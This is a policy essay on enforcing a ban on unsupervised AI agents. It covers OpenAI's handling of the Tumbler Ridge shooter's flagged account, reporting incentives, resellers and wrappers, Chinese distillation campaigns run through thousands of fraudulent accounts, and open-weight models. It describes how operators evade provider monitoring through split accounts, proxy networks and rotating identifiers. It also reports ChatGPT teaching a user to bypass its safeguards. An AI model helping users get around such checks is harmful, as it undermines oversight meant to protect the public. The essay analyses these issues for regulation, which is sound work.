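Providers delete most content within weeks, so evidence will be lost unless someone stops the deletion. Holding everything from every flagged account would mean keeping the private content of thousands of innocent customers. A reasonable compromise is to hold an account's content briefly when the search flags it, and longer only if a reviewer still suspects a violation after contacting the customer.

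Bill C-34, an online safety bill before the Parliament of Canada, contains a rule for social media that is a useful model. A platform that takes down content inciting violence would have to preserve it, with related data, for one year. The platform would then have to destroy anything it would not otherwise have kept, unless a court order or a police preservation demand required it to keep the material longer. The bill does not extend this rule to chatbots.

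### Deciding whether to report

In June 2025, OpenAI had to decide how to act on a ChatGPT account belonging to Jesse Van Rootselaar, a teenager in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. The company's automated system had flagged the account for "gun violence activity and planning", in the words of a lawsuit quoted in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026). OpenAI banned the account and did not tell the police. On February 10, 2026, Van Rootselaar killed eight people, six of them at a school, and then died by suicide.

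Sixteen days later Ann O'Leary, OpenAI's vice president of global policy, explained the decision in a letter to Canada's AI minister. O'Leary (2026) wrote that human reviewers had considered both a ban and a police referral, but did not find the "credible and imminent planning" that the company then required for a referral. The ban also failed to keep Van Rootselaar from opening a second account. OpenAI's system for catching returning users missed it, and the company found it only after the shooter's name became public.

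Accounts differ on who made the decision. Employees debated referring the account to the police before OpenAI's leadership decided against it, according to *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act* (Owen and Hayes, 2026), a memo to Canadian ministers from a research center at McGill University. Lawsuits by victims and witnesses allege that OpenAI's investigators recommended telling the police and that the team responsible for public relations overruled them. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told NPR that public relations played no part and that the head of that team was not involved. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has apologized to the town for not alerting the police.

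British Columbia sued OpenAI on September 21. The province wants damages and a court order changing how the company handles such conversations (Bot Mutiny, *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting*, 2026). The suit depends on a duty to warn that no court has applied to an AI company, according to Sharma's *B.C. sues OpenAI* (2026). Later that month, an American journalist revealed that ChatGPT had taught the shooter how to get around its safeguards (Vennavally-Rao, *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI*, 2026).

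OpenAI has loosened its criteria for referring a case. The user no longer has to have discussed the target, means and timing of an attack, and mental health and behavioral experts help assess difficult cases. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would have reported the account under the new criteria. She also promised a direct contact for Canadian police and better detection of banned users who return.

OpenAI made more than 200 police referrals in the third quarter of 2026. Rijo's *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (2026) points out that the company gave no baseline, and Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) says it gave no breakdown. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the looser criteria are identifying dangerous people or mostly sending police to the homes of people who pose no danger, such as novelists and angry teenagers. Regular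 reports are due from early 2027.

Canada's politicians have so far preferred disclosure rules to a duty to report threats to police. Bill C-34 would make chatbot companies tell a new regulator how often they notify police of a threat to someone's life and what criteria, "if any", they use to decide, so a company with no criteria could comply by saying it has none.

Some critics think that is too weak. CIPPIC, a Canadian technology-law clinic, argues that voluntary promises like OpenAI's need to be backed by enforceable duties, and Tim Marple, a former OpenAI investigator, told NPR that companies should not be left to regulate themselves. Others worry that regulation could go too far. Experts quoted in BetaKit's *OpenAI connection to Tumbler Ridge tragedy* urged caution about a reporting law on privacy grounds, and Epoch Times' *Bill C-34’s AI provisions put privacy and access to information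 at risk* warns that even the disclosure rule could expose more conversations to police review. Hearings were due to begin in mid-November, according to *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?* (Geist, 2026). The minister has since said he is open to amendments, according to Global News' *Liberals open to amending digital safety bill, minister says*.

A provider enforcing an autonomy ban would need to determine whether the traders' agent is currently supervised, which a phone call can help establish. That is easier than predicting what a person will do months later, as OpenAI's reviewers had to. But the provider would have less justification for volunteering the information to the authorities. When a government requests user data without legal process, OpenAI provides it only in an emergency that threatens death or serious injury (OpenAI, 2026). An unattended trading agent is unlikely to qualify,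 so the law would have to specify when a provider may report one.

The provider should report operators who lied in their registration, came back after a ban or caused serious harm. An annual count would be enough for the rest, including the traders if they hire a night supervisor after the first warning.

### Correcting mistakes

Figures from Ireland give some idea of how often reports are wrong. American technology companies report suspected child abuse images to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), which passes the reports to police around the world. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties obtained figures showing that Irish police received 4,192 of these reports in 2020. Police confirmed 852 (20 percent) as abuse material and found that 471 (11 percent) were not. The rest included material that was not clearly criminal or that police could not pursue, so the error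 rate is uncertain. Police kept data on the people they had cleared.

A customer may not get a closed account back even after being cleared of wrongdoing. In 2022 Kashmir Hill reported in *The New York Times* on a San Francisco father who had photographed his son's infection for a doctor. Google's software flagged the pictures, and the company reported him and closed his account, which held his email, contacts and phone number. The police investigated and cleared him, but Google still refused to restore the account.

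OpenAI lets users appeal, and says it reviews appeals to confirm the outcome. A low success rate for appeals would not prove that the bans were accurate, because some innocent customers give up and others don't know what evidence to send. For example, the broker could send screenshots of the dispatcher's screen, but only if it knew that supervision was the issue.

An appeal under an autonomy ban should therefore include the reason for the suspension, a reviewer who did not make the first decision, and a deadline measured in hours for businesses whose work has stopped. Bill C-34 would give social media users part of this, but it has nothing similar for chatbot users. When a platform removes intimate images or child abuse material, the user who posted it could make a case and then ask for reconsideration.

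### What the law could require

A provider will follow these steps carefully only if the law makes that worthwhile. Legislators have four main tools, which they can combine.

| Legal tool | What it does | How a provider may respond |
|---|---|---|
| Duty to search | Requires a search for prohibited agents | Runs the required search and no other |
| Duty to report | Requires a report of any violation the provider notices | Avoids looking |
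| Liability for knowing service | Penalizes a provider that keeps serving a violator it knows about | Avoids records, or drops whole groups of customers |
| Good-faith protection | Blocks lawsuits over honest reports and suspensions | Acts sooner, and perhaps with less care |

US law on child abuse images requires companies to report the images they find and protects the companies from lawsuits. It expressly does not require them to search, partly because courts might treat a government-ordered search as the government's own, which would normally need a warrant.

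Many large companies search anyway. OpenAI sent NCMEC 126,597 reports in the first half of 2026, according to its *Trust & transparency*. At that rate, it files about 300 child-safety reports for every police referral over violence, and no comparable federal law requires those referrals. The legal duty explains only part of this difference. An illegal image is also much easier to recognize than a violent plan, and OpenAI may file several reports about one user.

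Companies have strong reasons of their own to keep child abuse images off their services, but less reason to look for unattended agents, because the owners of those agents are paying customers. On its own, a duty to report would therefore probably produce few reports.

Some companies have abandoned a line of business to avoid liability for knowingly serving wrongdoers. In 2018 Congress made websites liable for knowingly assisting sex trafficking, and Craigslist closed its entire personal ads section within days. An AI provider might likewise refuse all small trading firms. It might also offer zero data retention more widely so that it knows less about what its customers do. Courts can treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge, but a prosecutor would have to prove that the provider meant to stay ignorant.

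Heavy fines for missed violations create a different problem. Suppose *p* is the chance that a flagged account is running a prohibited agent, *d* the chance that the government would discover the provider's silence, *F* the fine, and *c* the cost of filing a report. The provider saves money by reporting whenever:

*p* × *d* × *F* > *c*

With a fine of $1 million, a 10 percent chance of discovery and a filing cost of $50, the provider should report any account with more than a 1-in-2,000 chance of being prohibited. The chance for an account with an unreviewed flag is about 1 in 24, so the provider would send all 21,700 flags to the government and save the $651,000 it would have spent reviewing them.

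The economist Előd Takáts analyzed this behavior among banks in *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (2011). He showed that too many reports can leave investigators with less useful information, and suggested lower fines and a fee for each report. In the example, a $5,000 government fee would raise the provider's cost of filing a report to $5,050. With the fine still at $1 million and the chance of discovery at 10 percent, the cutoff would rise to 5,050 ÷ 100,000, or about 5 percent. An unreviewed flag has a 4 percent chance of being a real violation, just below the cutoff, so the provider would have to review its flags to find the ones worth reporting. But a fee would discourage a provider from reporting a real violation that it could quietly ignore.

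A better design would fine providers for skipping the procedure rather than for every agent they miss. It would require them to search for unregistered agents that can act on outside systems, and would protect them from lawsuits only if they reviewed the flag and tried to reach the customer. The broker could then sue a provider that cut it off without trying to reach it. The government would have to update the required search often.

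### What bank reports achieve

BlueDot Impact, an organization that teaches AI safety, lists suspicious activity reports among the banking practices that AI companies could adopt. US financial institutions filed about 4.6 million of them in fiscal year 2023. A bank generally must file a report within 30 days of detecting suspicious activity, or within 60 days if it cannot identify a suspect.

Most reports lead to no follow-up that the bank can see. In 2018 the Bank Policy Institute, a trade group, published a survey of 19 banks that had reviewed about 16 million alerts in a year and filed some 640,000 reports. At the median bank, 4 percent of reports prompted a follow-up inquiry from law enforcement. If that rate held across all 19 banks, investigators followed up on about one alert in 625. The banks spent about $2.4 billion on compliance, or $3,750 per report, although that total also covered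 other duties. Europol, the EU's police agency, estimated in 2017 that European authorities investigated about 10 percent of reports further.

Authorities recover little criminal money. Europol estimated that EU countries confiscated about 1.1 percent of criminal profits between 2010 and 2014. In *Anti-Money Laundering* (2020), Ronald Pol, a researcher on financial crime, estimated that the worldwide anti-money-laundering system affects less than 0.1 percent of criminal finances, and that compliance costs more than a hundred times what authorities recover.

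Defenders reply that recovered money is the wrong measure, because the rules also deter crime and help investigators. In 2023 the Internal Revenue Service said that the main suspect had a related filing in more than 83 percent of the criminal investigations it had recommended for prosecution over three years. But those filings may not have started or helped the cases, and American institutions file so many reports that some suspects would have one anyway. Michael Levi, Peter Reuter and Terence Halliday argued in *Can the AML System Be Evaluated Without Better Data?* (2018) that the evidence is too poor to judge whether the system works. That is a fair objection to Pol's precise ratios, since nobody knows how much criminal money exists, but it is a weak defense of the system because it gives no evidence that the benefits justify the high cost.

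An AI provider is much better placed than a bank to stop a violation itself. A bank that notices drug money usually sees only the payments, not the dealing, so its report matters mainly if the police act on it. The traders' violation runs on the provider's own computers, so the provider can end it without help from the police. The low share of bank reports that investigators use is therefore a strong argument against copying mass reporting, but a weaker one against having providers look for violations and stop them.

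Banks have an easier task in other respects. They can trace money months after a payment, whereas an old report about an agent may describe software that no longer exists. Banks can also learn what laundering looks like from decades of prosecutions, while AI providers have no prosecutions for unlawful autonomy to learn from.

### Warning other providers

If the platform closes the traders' account, they can open one with a competitor the same afternoon. Section 314(b) of the USA PATRIOT Act of 2001 gives banks in the United States legal protection when they warn one another about suspected money laundering. AI companies have also begun to exchange some information. In 2025 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, announced that its members had agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities.

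A warning about a banned customer would have to identify the people involved, because the traders could register a new company in a day. The verified names of the beneficial owners would connect the new company to the banned one. A fingerprint of the agent's instructions would be much less useful, since changing one word of the instructions would change the fingerprint.

Sharing also spreads mistakes. If one provider wrongly bans 100 lawful businesses, they can normally switch to another. But if every major provider refuses anyone on a shared list, all 100 lose access to the best models, and some will close. A company could also make false complaints to try to get a rival listed.

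Antitrust law is a further obstacle, because competitors that agree not to serve a customer may be organizing an illegal boycott. The risk is lower if they share facts and each company makes its own decision, but a small provider may follow a shared list instead of checking accounts itself. In 2015, Congress gave companies an antitrust exemption for exchanging information about cyber threats, and a ban on autonomy could include a similarly narrow exemption.

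Some protections could be modeled on existing blacklists. ChexSystems, which American banks consult before opening accounts, must let people see their records and investigate disputes, usually within 30 days. These rights come from a consumer law, so they might not cover the broker, which is a business. Under COSMIC, which Singapore launched with six large banks in 2024, a bank is expected to let a customer explain before it ends the relationship over information shared through the system.

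When providers share records of customers banned for breaking autonomy limits, they should include only violations that they have confirmed and that the customer has had time to appeal. Each record should state what happened and expire after a year or two. A new provider that sees the record should ask for proof of supervision before enabling spending tools. A trading firm banned for running an agent unsupervised overnight could then still buy a model to summarize the news, and would get its order-placing tool back once it showed that someone could be reached during the night.

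## Wrappers, resellers and split accounts

The account an agent uses often belongs to a company between the provider and whoever runs the agent. In those cases, a provider that blocks the account or phones its owner wrongly assumes that the owner runs the agent.

Suppose the four traders go back to the trading product they started with, and its maker has 400 customers with similar agents. At 1,152 requests a day each, the cloud platform receives 460,800 requests a day from a single account, or about five every second. The platform has verified the wrapper company and its owners, but it doesn't know who the traders are. The account runs and uses an order-placing tool around the clock, all week. If one of the 400 firms had nobody on duty, the platform couldn't tell from the account's metadata.

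A platform that keeps the text could in principle tell the 400 agents apart by their different holdings. If the wrapper company has zero data retention, the platform has only metadata, and the cached instructions don't help distinguish the agents because all 400 begin with the same ones.

Most wrappers are lawful and ordinary. A homework tutor, a hospital's appointment line and a coding assistant may send their users' words to another company's model. Their makers have good reason to keep customers' names from the model's developer, which may sell a competing product.

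Few figures exist on how much model use passes through intermediaries. *KeyPooling* (2026) estimates that OpenRouter handled about 2 percent of the world's language-model tokens in May 2026. That figure covers only one company and leaves out every wrapper that buys directly from a provider, which together probably account for much more.

### What the provider can still see

| Case | Whom the provider has verified | What it can still see | What it cannot see |
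|---|---|---|---|
| Honest wrapper | The wrapper company | All the wrapper's traffic, and its text if the provider keeps it | Which customer sent which request |
| Reseller that does not check customers | The reseller, or whoever opened accounts for it | Use that does not fit the account, and payment details or network addresses that several accounts share | The customers, whom the reseller may not know either |
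| Stolen credentials | The victim | A change from the account's past behavior | The thief |
| One operator with many accounts or several providers | Each account holder, perhaps under different names | Links among its own accounts | Requests that go to other providers |

An honest wrapper company is the easiest of these to deal with, because it can give an investigator the traders' names the same day. It also has better evidence about supervision than the platform does, because its records show when someone at the firm last logged in, opened an alert or changed a setting. If nobody has done any of these since Monday, the wrapper company has good reason to call the firm.

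A reseller that never asked for names can't supply them, even under a court order. The victim of a stolen key will usually cooperate and can end the misuse by changing the key, but has to notice the misuse first. Intermediaries add to the risk of theft because their software often stores keys for many customers. Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *What the Middleman Delivers*, cite a vulnerability in one such program, LiteLLM, that could expose the keys it managed.

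The hardest case is work split among several providers. Each provider's log may be complete and accurate but show only a harmless-looking part of the work. A company whose model summarizes the news for the traders' agent sees no order-placing tool and has no reason to suspect that another company's model chooses the trades.

### The copying campaigns

The best evidence about how well providers identify the customers behind resellers and split accounts comes from a different offense, unauthorized distillation. Distillation means training one AI model on the outputs of a stronger one. Developers often do this lawfully with their own models, but American AI companies accuse Chinese competitors of distilling American models through accounts that violate the American companies' terms of service.

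In February 2026 OpenAI told a House committee that accounts associated with employees of the Chinese company DeepSeek had reached its models through third-party routers that masked the origin of the requests. It also described networks of unauthorized resellers and said that copying of its models had continued despite its attempts to stop it (Taipei Times, 2026). Lawfare noted that Google had reported a case involving 100,000 queries to Gemini.

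Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), published on February 23, attributes more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, made through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to three Chinese AI companies. In June, Anthropic accused a fourth, Alibaba, in a letter to two senators that Reuters obtained (Freifeld (2026), in *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*).

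| Company accused | Exchanges | Accounts | Dates | What identified it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Part of the 24,000 | Not given | Synchronized traffic, shared payment methods, and metadata that led to specific researchers |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Hundreds | Not given | Metadata that matched the public profiles of senior staff |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Part of the 24,000 | Not given, but still running when Anthropic found it | Metadata, technical infrastructure, and timing that matched its product plans |
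| Alibaba | Over 28.8 million | Almost 25,000 | April 22 to June 5, 2026 | Not given |

The Alibaba figures show how much splitting can reduce the activity on each account. The accounts averaged about 1,150 exchanges each over 45 days, or 26 a day. The traders' single agent sends that many requests in about half an hour. Some accounts must have been busier than average, but a search for heavy or continuous use would probably have missed most of them.

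Anthropic found the February campaigns largely by comparing accounts with one another, and the names on the accounts do not seem to have helped much. A request for careful data analysis looks harmless on its own, but suspicious when variations of it arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts. The company also compared network addresses, and sometimes got confirmation from other companies that had seen the same actors.

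The resellers made this harder. Anthropic says that one proxy network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once, spread its traffic across Anthropic's own API and third-party cloud platforms, and mixed the copying with unrelated customers' requests. When Anthropic banned an account, a new one took its place.

Anthropic said in February that it had strengthened verification for educational accounts, security research programs and startups, which fraudsters used most. The Alibaba campaign began 58 days later and was larger than the other three combined. Stronger checks on these accounts did not stop a determined and well-funded customer. Detection worked better, since Anthropic measured the campaign and wrote to the senators within five days of its last recorded exchange.

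The US government has since made the same accusations more broadly. In April a White House memo described "tens of thousands of proxy accounts" (quoted in ASIS International's *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in ‘Industrial-Scale Campaign’*). The same month, the House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously approved a bill to identify, punish and deter the copying, according to the Washington think tank CNAS (2026).

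In September the NSA, CISA and FBI issued a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). They named six companies, the four Anthropic had named plus StepFun and Z.AI, and said the copying began in late 2024 or earlier. They wrote that the companies got access through ordinary APIs, cloud platforms, shared premium subscriptions, aggregators that obscure information about users, and a gray market of resellers known as "transfer stations". They listed warning signs such as new accounts that immediately use their full allowance, subscriptions used far more than their price suggests, and traffic on the scale of a large company.

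The agencies say DeepSeek copied Claude Sonnet 4.5 by mid-2025, but Anthropic released that model in September 2025. The agencies may also have relied on the AI companies' own data, in which case their agreement with Anthropic is weaker evidence than it appears. Anthropic is accusing competitors and supports the export controls that restrict them, but it published specific numbers and methods, and OpenAI described similar use of routers and resellers.

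The copying has apparently continued. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese documents, including papers, patents and job advertisements, and found increasingly sophisticated ways of using American models' output, according to AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, nonetheless thinks copying has a technical solution. Semafor's *OpenAI’s Brockman says distillation is a technical problem* reports that the company's defenses include machine learning and human review.

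Investigators enforcing a ban on autonomy would have less evidence than those looking for model copying. Copying a model takes many similar exchanges, so the accounts involved resemble one another. A single trading agent produces far less traffic, and its requests may look no different from those of other trading firms. But shared payment methods and network addresses can link two accounts as well as they can link 20,000, so the platform should look for those first.

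### What unofficial resellers deliver

Many people who use unofficial resellers have nothing to do with copying campaigns. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied academic researchers, who often turn to these services because official access is expensive or unavailable in their country. They began with 2,113 papers with published code from two 2024 conferences. Of these, 92 used a language model's API, and 21 of the 92 used at least one unofficial service. They then traced those services' addresses through other published code and found 17 services in 187 papers.

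For law enforcement, the most important finding is how little anyone knows about the sellers. Individuals who didn't clearly disclose their identities ran 15 of the 17 services, and only one had a valid corporate registration. Four of the services had closed by the time the researchers wrote up their results. Eleven used the same family of free software, which suggests that a closed service is fairly easy to replace. A legal duty to verify customers would have little effect on sellers the regulator can't find.

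Zhang and colleagues also tested whether three of the services delivered the models they sold. They compared answers from 24 model offerings with the characteristic answers of known models, and 11 did not match. On a set of medical questions, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about 84 percent through Google's API and about 37 percent through the resellers. The three were among the most popular services, so the results may not apply to the other 14.

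Wu and colleagues ran a broader test in 2026, on 20 services offering GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5 or both. Half charged less than the official price and half the same or more. The researchers sent each service and the official API questions that the real model answers correctly and cheaper models tend to miss. Seven of the ten cheaper services gave noticeably different answers from the official API for at least one model, compared with two of the other ten. With so few services, the difference between the groups could be due to chance. When the researchers repeated the tests 11 to 18 days later, six services gave noticeably different answers both times.

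Different answers do not prove that the reseller swapped the model, since it might have changed the instructions or settings. But if the traders pay a reseller for Claude and it secretly sends their requests to a cheaper model run by someone else, Anthropic cannot detect the substitution and has no record of the agent. An investigator who asks Anthropic for the logs will find nothing and might wrongly conclude that the agent did not exist.

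A reseller's own records may be too inaccurate to fill the gap. Five services reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the official API counted for identical requests. The traders' requests contain about 2,600 input tokens each, so even the smallest of these overcounts would make them look more than twice their real size.

Four services also returned tool calls when the request included an instruction not to use tools, although none did so in the second round. A customer who relied on that instruction to keep an agent from trading could have found it placing orders. The customer's own software should therefore enforce such limits too. Wu and colleagues did not choose their services at random, and the resellers they missed could well be worse. They sent every request from the United States and, as they expanded the sample, left out services that required payment in cryptocurrency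 or lacked an English interface.

### Closing the gaps

Legislators could respond in four ways, and each costs small firms something different.

| Remedy | Main cost to a small firm | What it would close |
|---|---|---|
| Duties passed down the chain | Checking customers, keeping logs and following up suspicions | Honest wrappers |
| A pseudonymous identifier for each end user | Some programming, and a secret key to protect | Honest wrappers, at lower cost |
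| An identifier for each agent | Registration, and lost business while unregistered | Much of the splitting, where outside services insist on identifiers |
| Audits of resellers | An annual fee, possibly tens of thousands of dollars | Some resellers that do not check customers |

**Passing duties down.** The platform could require wrapper companies to verify their own customers, keep logs and check for unsupervised agents, much as the 2024 Commerce draft would have done for foreign resellers. For a wrapper with 400 customers, suppose each check costs $2 plus 15 minutes of staff time at $60 an hour:

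400 × ($2 + $15) = $6,800

If each customer pays $50 a month, the cost per customer is about a third of one month's revenue, and the company pays most of it only once. The fixed costs are harder to bear for a startup with three customers, because it needs the same written procedures and someone to follow up on a suspicious agent at night.

An exemption for small wrappers would help startups, but it would also attract the customers who most want to avoid a check. A better exemption would cover wrappers whose products cannot act on outside systems, such as homework tutors. A trading product would still have all the new duties, whatever its size.

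Ansari cites a proposal that governments start with voluntary guidance and duties on the original developer before regulating the companies that build on its models. That order makes sense when the developer can fix the problem, but here only the wrapper company knows which customer has stopped logging in.

Dividing the work also makes it easier for everyone to assume that someone else is doing it. In *Regulating AI Agents*, Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) examine how the EU's AI Act splits obligations among the model's provider, the company that builds a system on it and the organization that uses the system. They argue that agents widen the existing gaps in what each party knows, and that requiring providers to disclose information does not adequately address fragmented responsibility. An autonomy law should therefore name the company that must call the traders. The obvious choice is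 the company that sells to them directly, with the platform checking that it made the call.

**Identifying the end user.** The wrapper company could instead attach a code to each request that stays the same for each customer but does not reveal a name. If *k* is a secret key that only the wrapper company holds, and *H* is a function that is easy to compute but impractical to reverse, then:

code = *H*(*k*, customer number)

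If the wrapper company made codes from customers' email addresses without a secret key, the platform could run the same calculation on a list of known addresses and see which codes matched.

With these codes, the platform can again see that one customer's agent has run without a break for a week. It can ask the wrapper company about that customer, or block the order-placing tool for that code without affecting the other 399 firms. By 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic had optional fields for such codes in their APIs, so making the codes mandatory would require little new technology.

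Websites are starting to use a similar idea. *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues* (Rijo, 2026) describes a "Hashed User ID" from Cloudflare, a company that protects websites from unwanted traffic. The ID lets a website act against one abusive user of a shared AI agent without blocking the agent's other users.

A dishonest wrapper company could give a valued customer a new code every day. The platform might notice if the company did this for everyone, since 400 paying customers should not produce 12,000 codes a month, but it would probably miss a single customer. The codes also differ between wrappers, so they do not reveal a firm that splits its work between two of them. A single code for each person everywhere would solve that problem, but it would also let companies track a person's AI use across services, and catching a few more trading agents does not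 justify that.

*IDs for AI Systems* (2024), by Alan Chan and colleagues, proposed giving identifiers to individual running instances of AI systems. Anyone dealing with an instance could use its identifier to look up information such as whom to contact if it malfunctions. Chan and colleagues thought identifiers were most worthwhile for systems that can have large effects, for example by making financial transactions or contacting people.

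For the traders, the exchange would receive the agent's identifier with each order. This gives it an advantage over a model provider, because it receives all the orders no matter how many companies' models helped to choose them. The exchange could see that the same agent had traded all week and look up the person responsible for it. It may not need a new system to do this, because a regulated exchange has normally verified its traders already, and it issued the key that their software trades with. Email services and websites usually know much less about their users.

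Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, call tying each AI action to a human "thin identification" and compare it to know-your-customer rules in banking. They propose a new kind of company that humans own and AIs run, with a digital certificate for every act the company takes. They think voluntary adoption would not be enough. Such a company would fit oddly with a ban on autonomy, since its purpose is to let AIs manage a business. The certificates could still be useful without the company, because an investigator could use them to trace an order to a person.

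Small firms could have trouble getting agent identifiers. Cloudflare already recognizes some agents by cryptographic signatures, and Lee's *The age of agents* presents this as a way to tell helpful automated visitors from harmful ones. But Agent Community, a website critical of Cloudflare's program, says operators must apply, meet a minimum volume of traffic, and lose their listing if their traffic drops off. A four-person firm might not qualify. If the law makes identifiers compulsory, the government should provide a free register with no minimum volume. Outside services would also have to refuse automated visitors without identifiers, because an operator with something to hide would otherwise leave the identifier off.

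**Auditing resellers.** A provider can test an unofficial reseller more thoroughly than Wu and colleagues could, because it can check its own logs. It can buy a little access, send distinctive requests and search the logs for them to find out which account the reseller is using. This is cheap, since many of the services Wu and colleagues sampled accepted deposits of $15 or less. But if the reseller uses a network of 20,000 accounts, each test may expose only one.

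Formal audits mainly affect resellers that are willing to undergo them. They would let a provider supply approved resellers and refuse the rest, but this would drive some small, honest resellers out of business. Researchers in countries that providers don't officially serve would also lose access, unless providers found a lawful way to supply them.

The security agencies recommend that AI companies, cloud platforms and aggregators compare information to detect customers who split their work among several providers. In testimony to the Senate Judiciary Committee, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner (2026) also favored sharing threat intelligence, and cautioned that some measures against copying could make American companies less competitive. To enforce an autonomy ban, the companies would need to compare payment details and network addresses as well as lists of banned customers, because an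 agent that uses four providers may never have been banned by any of them.

The agencies also suggest giving suspected copiers subtly altered answers to make them less useful for training. Providers should not do this to suspected autonomous agents. Most flagged accounts would be innocent, and the freight broker's agent could send trucks to the wrong places for days before anyone realized why. Even if the provider were right about the traders, it would be giving bad information to an agent that nobody is watching.

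Stolen keys need a separate solution, because the customer they were stolen from has already passed every check. Providers can limit the damage by issuing keys that expire and by accepting requests only from approved network addresses, as OpenAI does for its most specialized cyber model. Small firms could easily manage expiring keys, but address restrictions are awkward for anyone whose software moves between rented machines.

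## Open-weight models on rented hardware

The four traders could also stop buying answers from AI companies and run a published model themselves. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reports that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released the model's parameters on November 4, 2026, and that anyone can now download and deploy it independently. With their own copy, the traders' software would send every request to a machine under their control. Moonshot would not receive these requests, so it would have no log of them and no account to close.

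The model is far too big for an office computer, so the traders would still need someone else's processors. They could pay a company to run the model for them, or rent bare processors and run it themselves.

### Hosting and renting compared

A commercial host runs an open-weight model on its own servers, answers requests through an API and charges by the token. It is an inference provider, and it can keep the same request log as a platform that sells a closed model. Hosts handle a great deal of traffic. One of them, Fireworks, was processing more than 40 trillion tokens a day in August, twice the volume of OpenAI's API at the end of March, according to Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*

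Closing an account does less damage to a customer who uses an open-weight model, because another host can offer the same model. The traders would change a web address and an API key, and their agent would run as before. A customer banned from a closed model usually has to rebuild the agent around a different one.

A compute provider rents out the processors and leaves the customer to install everything.

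| | Commercial host | Compute provider |
|---|---|---|
| What the traders buy | Answers, by the token | Processors, by the hour |
| What it records at 3:05 a.m. | Account, time, token counts, tools and perhaps the text | A few seconds of heavy processor load |
| Evidence of trading | A call to `place_order` | Perhaps a connection to the exchange's network address |
| What it can shut off | One tool or one account | The whole machine |
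| Who holds the request log | The host | The traders, if they choose to keep one |

Network traffic is the compute provider's best clue. If the traders' whole system runs on the rented machine, the provider can record an encrypted connection to a cryptocurrency exchange every five minutes, all night, but ordinary trading software without AI makes the same connections. The traders could also run the scaffolding on an office laptop and use the rented machine only for the model. The provider would then record only encrypted traffic to and from one office.

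If the operator owns the machine and keeps it at home, no provider is involved at all.

### How far open models trail closed ones

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures each open-weight model's lag from the first day a publicly available closed model matched its score on a broad index of ability. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot released its parameters. By December 3 it was 93 days behind, since a gap measured this way widens daily until a better open-weight model appears. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind. Earlier flagship models trailed by between 71 days (Meta's Llama 3.1 405B) and 130 days (DeepSeek-R1) at release, so there is no clear trend. AI companies may also have reached these scores earlier with models they kept private.

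Long tasks matter more for a ban on autonomy. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) uses METR's tests to estimate that open-weight models trail by about 4.4 months in the length of task they can complete half the time. METR measures length by how long a skilled person would need. The length that closed models could manage had been doubling every 5.5 months, so a lag of 4.4 months corresponds to a ratio of:

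2^(4.4 ÷ 5.5) ≈ 1.74

When the best open-weight model can manage an eight-hour task, the best closed model can manage a task of about 14 hours. Open-weight models were improving faster, with the length of task they could manage doubling every 3.9 months. If both rates continued, open-weight models would catch up in about 11 months, but neither rate is certain to last that long.

Results on other tests are more uneven. The benchmark scores below come from *Kimi K3.1 Pro 출시* (2026), a post on a Korean programming forum. The ranking on real agent sessions comes from *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* by 问舟 (2026), published by the Chinese technology site ITHome. The cybersecurity estimate comes from *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* by Barry, published by the research group Epoch AI.

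| Test | What it measures | Best open-weight model | Closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Jobs on a computer's command line | Kimi K3.1 Pro, 65.7 | Claude Opus 5.5, 66.4 |
| ProgramBench | Rebuilding whole programs | Kimi K3.1 Pro, 31.5 | 65.0 |
| Agent Arena | Long agent sessions with real users | Kimi K3.1 Pro, 13th overall | First 12 places |
| Epoch's cybersecurity index | Hacking and defense tasks | GLM-5.3 | Reached the same level 6 to 7 months earlier |

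The Agent Arena result is probably the most useful of these, because AI companies often run benchmarks on their own models. It estimates how much better each model is than average, using signs such as users' corrections, complaints and failed commands in more than 17,500 sessions. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 5.1 percent better than average, and its predecessor was 0.9 percent better. The best open-weight model is therefore good at everyday agent work, but not among the leaders. It is much further behind on very large programming projects.

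An operator can narrow the gap between open-weight models and stronger closed ones by spending more on inference. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of DeepSeek-V3.2, an open-weight model that beat the generally stronger Gemini 3 on several benchmarks by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens.

### What the gap means for a ban

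The gap hardly matters for a ban on any unsupervised agent. The traders' agent does not need the best model, because many published models can do its four routine tasks, though perhaps not profitably. Even if open-weight developers never released another model, people could use the existing ones to break the ban for years.

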